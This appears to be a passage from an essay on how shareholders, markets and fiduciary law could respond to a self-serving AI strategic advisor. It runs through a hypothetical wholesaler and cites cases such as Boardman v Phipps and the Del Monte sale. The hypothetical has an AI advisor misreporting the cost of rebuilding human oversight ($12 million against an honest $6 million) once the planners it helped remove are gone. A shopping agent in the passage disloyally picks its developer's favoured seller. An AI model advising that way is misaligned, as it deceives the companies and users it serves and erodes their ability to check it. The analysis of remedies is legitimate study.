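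Shareholders need much less concern for others to vote for plan C in the wholesaler's case. With the present advisor, plan B is worth only $1 million more than plan C. If B also causes $10 million of expected harm to hospitals and patients, a shareholder votes for C when λ is above 0.1. The small difference in profit makes the bias hard to detect, but also cheap to correct before the planners leave. Shareholders are much more likely to keep a harmful plan when it is far more profitable.

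Companies don't usually ask shareholders to vote on such plans, and a takeover can override what most shareholders want. Suppose the board chooses plan C, and the company trades at its value of $102 million. A bidder who doesn't care about hospitals could offer $102.5 million, switch to plan B and gain half a million. The bidder also threatens to pay less later to anyone who refuses. Each shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she sells, even if most shareholders would have voted against the bid. A bidder who wanted to switch the company from plan B to plan C would lose money, because he would pay $103 million for a company and make it worth $102 million.

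Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They think it is weaker than it used to be, because American law now makes it hard for a bidder to offer the remaining shareholders less, and common takeover defences in effect force a vote. A profit difference of half a million dollars would not cover a bidder's legal fees, so the drift matters mainly when the difference is large. Hart and Zingales also assume in their model that people give weight to a harm only when they feel responsible for it, which is true of some shareholders but not others.

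One recent vote suggests that shareholders sometimes care how a company governs AI. UAO (2026), a site for investors who own the whole market, reports that the best-supported proposal on AI governance at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 received about 27% of the vote and failed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls roughly 61% of the votes, according to UAO. If he voted them all against the proposal, about 70% of the other votes were in favour. But the supporters may have expected better governance to protect Meta's profits, so the vote doesn't show that they would have given up profit for it.

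### Owners of the whole market

Harm that a company causes elsewhere may still reach its shareholders through the other companies they own. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2019) argues that investors with shares across the economy should want to stop one company from damaging the rest. Condon imagines the asset manager BlackRock forcing Chevron and Exxon to cut emissions by 40%. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion if their shares fell by 20%, but it would avoid an estimated $9.7 billion of damage to its other holdings, based on a standard economic model of climate change. Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification.

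An index fund that owns 5% of every listed company, including the wholesaler, would lose $50,000 (5% of $1 million) under plan C. It would gain 5% of whatever harm the other listed companies avoid, so it should prefer C if that harm is above $1 million. But if $9.5 million of the $10 million of harm falls on patients and public hospitals, the fund's share of the remaining $500,000 is only $25,000, and plan B is better for it.

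*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) makes this objection about climate change. Index funds lose money when climate change harms large companies, but not when it harms consumers or small firms. They also probably discount the future more steeply than society should. At 2%, $100 of harm in 50 years counts as $37 today, whereas at 7%, a typical stock market rate, it counts as about $3. The funds may also have little influence, because many companies are private or have a dominant shareholder, as Meta does. And an asset manager runs dozens of funds with different holdings, so a policy that helps one can hurt another.

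Broad ownership may even make investors care less about self-serving advice. If the AI developer is also listed, an index fund owns part of it. When the developer triples its fees, the fund's gain on the developer roughly offsets its loss on the wholesaler. Someone who owned only the wholesaler would object.

Voting policies and results give limited reason to expect investors who own shares across the whole market to act. The public pension funds of San Francisco and Vermont may vote against directors when poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, but a profitable plan would not meet that condition. Britain's Railpen instead treats AI as a risk to the whole economy. The argument that whole-market investors should act is most developed for climate change, yet *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that no environmental proposal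 won a majority in 2025 or 2026.

### What does the advisor's goal add?

If the moves that serve an AI advisor's goals are also the profitable ones, companies might make them even without self-serving advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system schemed to take it.

In their view, economies mostly serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because economies depend on people's work. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP and pay for labour is around 60%. If AI did most of the work, pay would shrink, and people would also have less power as consumers.

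Competition would push companies in that direction. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that don't. Companies would also stop training people for work they expected AI to take over, which would make AI more necessary. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The economy might keep growing throughout, so even an investor who owned all of it might see no financial reason to object.

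On this account, the wholesaler would have closed its planning department even with an honest advisor, because its rivals were closing theirs. Replacing a misaligned advisor with an honest one would not remove the pressure to keep up with them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how fast or far the process would go. Competition rewards a company for removing oversight only while doing so is profitable, and keeping a few reviewers can be more profitable than keeping none.

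Shareholders could also refuse to drop the planners, and Hart and Zingales show that competition can lower the cost of refusing. Suppose an item costs the wholesaler $8 to supply with AI alone and $9 with planners. At a price of $10, keeping the planners costs shareholders $1 an item. If competition pushes the price down to $8.50, a wholesaler with planners would close rather than sell at a loss, so refusing costs shareholders only the 50 cents an item they could have earned without planners. But the hospitals would then buy from rivals without planners, so the refusal would not protect anyone.

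One answer to the objection is that a self-serving advisor would settle near-ties the same way at many companies. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers each decide separately whether to keep some planners, written ordering rules and a second supplier, and all three decisions are near-ties. If honest advisors recommend keeping each safeguard half the time, about 125 wholesalers lose all three, compared with all 1,000 if every wholesaler has the same self-serving advisor. With honest advisors, the other 875 could keep at least some hospitals supplied if a widely used system failed.

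This is a good reason to care which way advisors lean, but it applies even if they have no goals. The bias toward AI that researchers have measured in current models could decide between nearly equal options in the same way. The answer also fails where dropping the safeguards is clearly more profitable, because honest advisors would then recommend it too.

A misaligned advisor's goal matters more when it and profit favor different decisions. Suppose that five years later the developer triples its fees, and rebuilding the planning department would cost $6 million and save $10 million. A company that closed the department only for profit now has a reason to reopen it, and an honest advisor would recommend doing so. A self-serving advisor could claim that rebuilding would cost $12 million, and with the planners gone, few people at the wholesaler could dispute the figure. The slack therefore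 grows as the company becomes more dependent, so the advisor can safely sacrifice more of the company's profit.

This answer requires the advisor to have the goal, because a general enthusiasm for AI would not lead it to mislead the board more as checking became harder. But the evidence for this answer is weaker. The goal would have to persist each time a newer model replaced the advisor, and the experiment in which models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly does not support the idea that present systems have such goals.

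### The duty of loyalty

Courts can act against an adviser who served himself even when his client profited. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a trustee, a company director or an agent, to put another person's interests before his own. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain this duty of loyalty with a buyer who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the buyer for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken the duty even though the buyer got the widgets at the price she accepted.

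The British case Boardman v Phipps (1967) went further, because the advisers were honest and their client made money. Tom Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned shares in a badly run textile company. He and Tom Phipps, a member of the family, used information they had obtained while representing the trust to buy most of the remaining shares for themselves. The trustees did not want to buy those shares and would have needed a court's permission to do so. The two men reorganised the company. The trust gained about £47,000 on its shares, and the two men made about £75,000 on theirs.

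John Phipps, another beneficiary of the trust, sued for his share of the £75,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that the men had to give up their profit because they had not obtained properly informed consent. It allowed them generous payment for their work. John Phipps had gained from the deal, but he stood to gain more by suing. Market discipline offers shareholders no such incentive to object to a plan that has already made them money.

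In Guth v Loft (1939), the president of the American sweet manufacturer Loft had acquired a large stake in the struggling Pepsi-Cola business and used Loft's money, staff and facilities to build it up. Delaware's Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares to Loft. The court explained that the rule applies even if the company suffered no loss, because its purpose is to remove the temptation to be disloyal by ensuring that a fiduciary can't keep the profit.

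A case about the sale of Del Monte Foods in 2011 is closer to strategic advice. Del Monte's board hired Barclays to advise it, but the bank also wanted to earn fees by lending to the buyer, and it hid this from the board at first. It also secretly helped bring two potential bidders together, although an agreement with Del Monte restricted such partnerships. Although the price was well above what the shares had recently traded for, a Delaware judge delayed the shareholder vote by 20 days so that other bidders could come forward. None did, and the sale went through at the original price, but Del Monte and Barclays later paid $89.4 million to settle the case.

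If a human consultant had recommended plan B to the wholesaler while taking a secret commission from the software supplier, the wholesaler could probably claim the commission, even if plan B was the best plan available.

### Why the duty fits an AI advisor poorly

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty, own property or pay damages. Riedl and Desai note that a legal agent agrees to act under someone else's control and may face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaviour, neither of which is true of software. In *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Wei Jiang, a finance professor at Emory University, adds that the usual legal remedies assume an agent with motives that someone can influence, deter or punish.

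The standard remedy, making the advisor hand over its profit, doesn't work either. Boardman had a profit to hand over, but an AI advisor that has become hard to replace has gained nothing that a court could transfer to the wholesaler. Without the prospect of that money, shareholders have little reason to sue over a profitable plan, just as they have little reason to sell their shares. If the advice served the developer, a court could at least calculate the developer's extra fees.

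Suing the directors would probably fail too. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith and do not replace it with their own. As Hart and Zingales observe, the rule shields boards from most such suits unless the directors enrich themselves. The wholesaler's directors read the plan, questioned the chief executive and gained nothing that other shareholders did not. A Delaware statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert. But it refers to advice from a "person", so one could argue that it does not cover advice from an AI system.

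Exposing the bias would make the directors' later decisions harder to defend. In the Del Monte case, the judge put most of the blame on Barclays but still held the board responsible for failing to supervise its adviser. Directors who had read the audit and kept following the advisor without further checks would find it harder to claim good faith. The rule would still protect their original decision to adopt plan B, which they made before anyone knew about the bias.

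The developer is a legal person, so shareholders or the company might sue it instead. In 2015, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a judgment of about $76 million against RBC Capital Markets, a bank that had advised the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale while trying to win business from the buyer. But the court held RBC liable for knowingly helping the directors breach their duties. That would be hard to prove if the developer didn't know about its model's goals, or if the directors had breached no duty.

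### Placing the duty on developers

Legal scholars and ethicists have proposed ways to make developers responsible. Riedl and Desai consider an AI shopping agent told to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and $450 and chooses the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with that seller. The customer gets what she asked for and may never learn about the lower price. Riedl and Desai want developers to train such agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law, and they suggest that liability might extend to companies that train or deploy disloyal ones.

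This proposal would cover an advisor that chose its maker's software over a better product. It is harder to apply when plan B is the most profitable plan, because a loyal advisor might have recommended it too. Loyalty would still have required the advisor to tell the board about plan C.

Jiang discusses a different approach, in which the company using an AI system or its developer could be liable for harm regardless of intent, much as manufacturers are for dangerous products. Plaintiffs would not have to prove the system's goals, but they would have to prove harm, and the wholesaler's shareholders have made money. This kind of liability could help the hospitals after a disaster, but it gives shareholders no claim over a profitable plan that has not yet gone wrong.

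Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, comes closest to the rule in Boardman. He argues that developers of AI assistants become fiduciaries when they design a system to present itself as acting for its users and people come to rely on it over time. A developer would then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and could break these duties without harming anyone. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business she personally profits from, and who is in breach even if the investment succeeds.

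Under Lange's proposal, a developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise, it must keep the conflict from affecting the system. For example, it could separate the staff who work to keep customers engaged from those who design the system's behaviour, allow independent reviews and record the reasons for design decisions. If it can neither eliminate the conflict nor keep it from affecting the system, it must stop the conflicted activity. Developers of strategic advisors could similarly keep their sales targets away from the people who train the model.

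Loyalty in this sense concerns the developer's interests. If the system has a goal of its own that the developer neither wanted nor profits from, the duty of care seems more relevant. Lange argues that developers must look for harmful patterns that users cannot see, and that a developer who could detect such a pattern but doesn't is already in breach. In the wholesaler's case, this would give the developer a reason to compare its advisor's recommendations across clients.

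Lange wrote about individual users, and his examples include companionship and emotional support. A wholesaler with lawyers can negotiate its contract, so a court might see less need to protect it. But the wholesaler can't inspect the model's training data, which leaves it partly in the position Lange describes. The developer might reply that it disclosed its interest in the contract and that the wholesaler consented. Lange notes that the law often enforces a fiduciary's undertaking even when a contract disclaims it, but the wholesaler would still have to show that the developer had made such an undertaking.
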